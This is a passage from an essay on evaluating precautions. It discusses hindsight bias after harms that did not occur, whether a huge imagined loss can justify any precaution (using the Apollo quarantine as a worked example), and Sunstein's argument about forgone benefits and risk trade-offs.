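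Both arguments are sound, so "hindsight bias" is not a reason to rule out every appeal to the outcome. But they have much less force when an unlikely harm fails to occur. Suppose a historian cannot tell whether the evidence before a precaution justified a 10% or a 1% estimate of visible harm, and thinks the two equally likely. After no harm, the chance that 1% was the right reading rises only from 50% to 52%. If harm had occurred, the chance that 10% was right would have risen to 91%. Hedden's argument therefore often supports a large revision after a disaster, but usually only a tiny one when no harm occurs. He also accepts that people can revise too much, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

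The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the argument to people's memories of their own opinions. Someone who is unsure how strongly they expected an event, but trusts their own judgment, should raise their estimate of that expectation once the event happens. A reader commented that the earlier probability is a fixed fact, which later news cannot change. That is true, but people can still revise their estimate of a fixed fact they don't know, as they do when they weigh a stone. If they wrote their opinion down at the time, looking it up is better than estimating it.

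Legal scholars raise a related objection. Wittlin writes in *Hindsight Evidence* that "bad outcomes can be indicative of bad decisionmaking". A surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient has probably been careless, because careful surgeons seldom do this. But when no harm follows a precaution, the outcome is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because most precautions against unlikely dangers end that way whether or not the people who ordered them were careful. A critic who suspects carelessness should look for something the decision-makers failed to do, such as a cheap test they never ran.

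### Can a huge imagined loss justify anything?

If the loss in the formula is large enough, even a tiny probability will outweigh any drawback of a precaution. A person could then justify almost any precaution by imagining a worse disaster.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) writes that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths justifies spending a lot of money on prevention, although the expected toll is one death. He notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. People who dislike large losses this much may reasonably buy some precautions that cost slightly more than the average loss they prevent, just as they buy insurance. But Sunstein thinks a huge investment against a one in a billion chance makes no sense unless the harm would be truly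 catastrophic.

The Apollo quarantine shows that the other terms still matter when the imagined loss is as bad as possible. Suppose a lunar germ would have killed everyone alive in 1966, about 3.4 billion people. Mueller's two estimates of the risk, one in a hundred million and one in a billion, then imply 34 or 3.4 expected deaths. A perfect quarantine at the $50 million Goddard was willing to spend would have cost about $1.5 million or $15 million for each expected life saved. If the quarantine stopped only a fifth of the risk, those figures would rise to about $7 million or $74 million. The cost per expected life saved therefore varies fifty-fold for the same imagined loss.

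Counting all the people who might have lived in the future makes the loss far larger, and the objection returns. The best reply is that other dangers threaten those future people too. Money spent on a one-in-a-billion risk can't be spent on a one-in-a-thousand risk of the same disaster, so even an enormous loss does not justify every precaution against it. The person who raises the alarm also needs some evidence for p, because the result depends mostly on that number and imagining a worse outcome does not support it.

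### Counting forgone benefits

A precaution can also cause harm by stopping something useful. Sunstein calls the benefits lost this way "opportunity benefits". His most familiar example is the delay in approving new medicines. Long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients may die while they wait for a good one.

A precaution can also replace one danger with another. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If strict limits on arsenic make a local water supply too expensive, people may dig private wells with even more arsenic. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people to protect them from radiation. Sunstein cites a researcher who complained that somebody should first have compared the harm relocation would prevent with the anxiety, depression and suicides it might cause.

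Spending on regulation may itself lead to deaths, because it can reduce people's incomes, and poorer people tend to have worse health. Sunstein cites one estimate of a death for every $7.25 million spent and another of a death for every $15 million. Economists dispute both the figures and the mechanism, which makes them a weak basis for rejecting any particular rule.

Sunstein concludes that the precautionary principle is useless in its strong form, which demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. Regulating and not regulating each create such risks, so the principle forbids both. He does not object to weaker versions, which hold only that people do not need certainty before they act. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning,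 and still stronger evidence legal controls.

His argument refutes the slogan "better safe than sorry", but not the expected-loss test, which can count forgone benefits as losses. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and a regulator wants to delay it for six months to look for a fatal side effect. If the drug doesn't have the side effect, 500 people will die because of the delay. If there is a 5% chance that it does, and an 80% chance that the extra tests would detect it, the delay is worthwhile only if the side effect would kill over about 12,000 more people than the drug would save.
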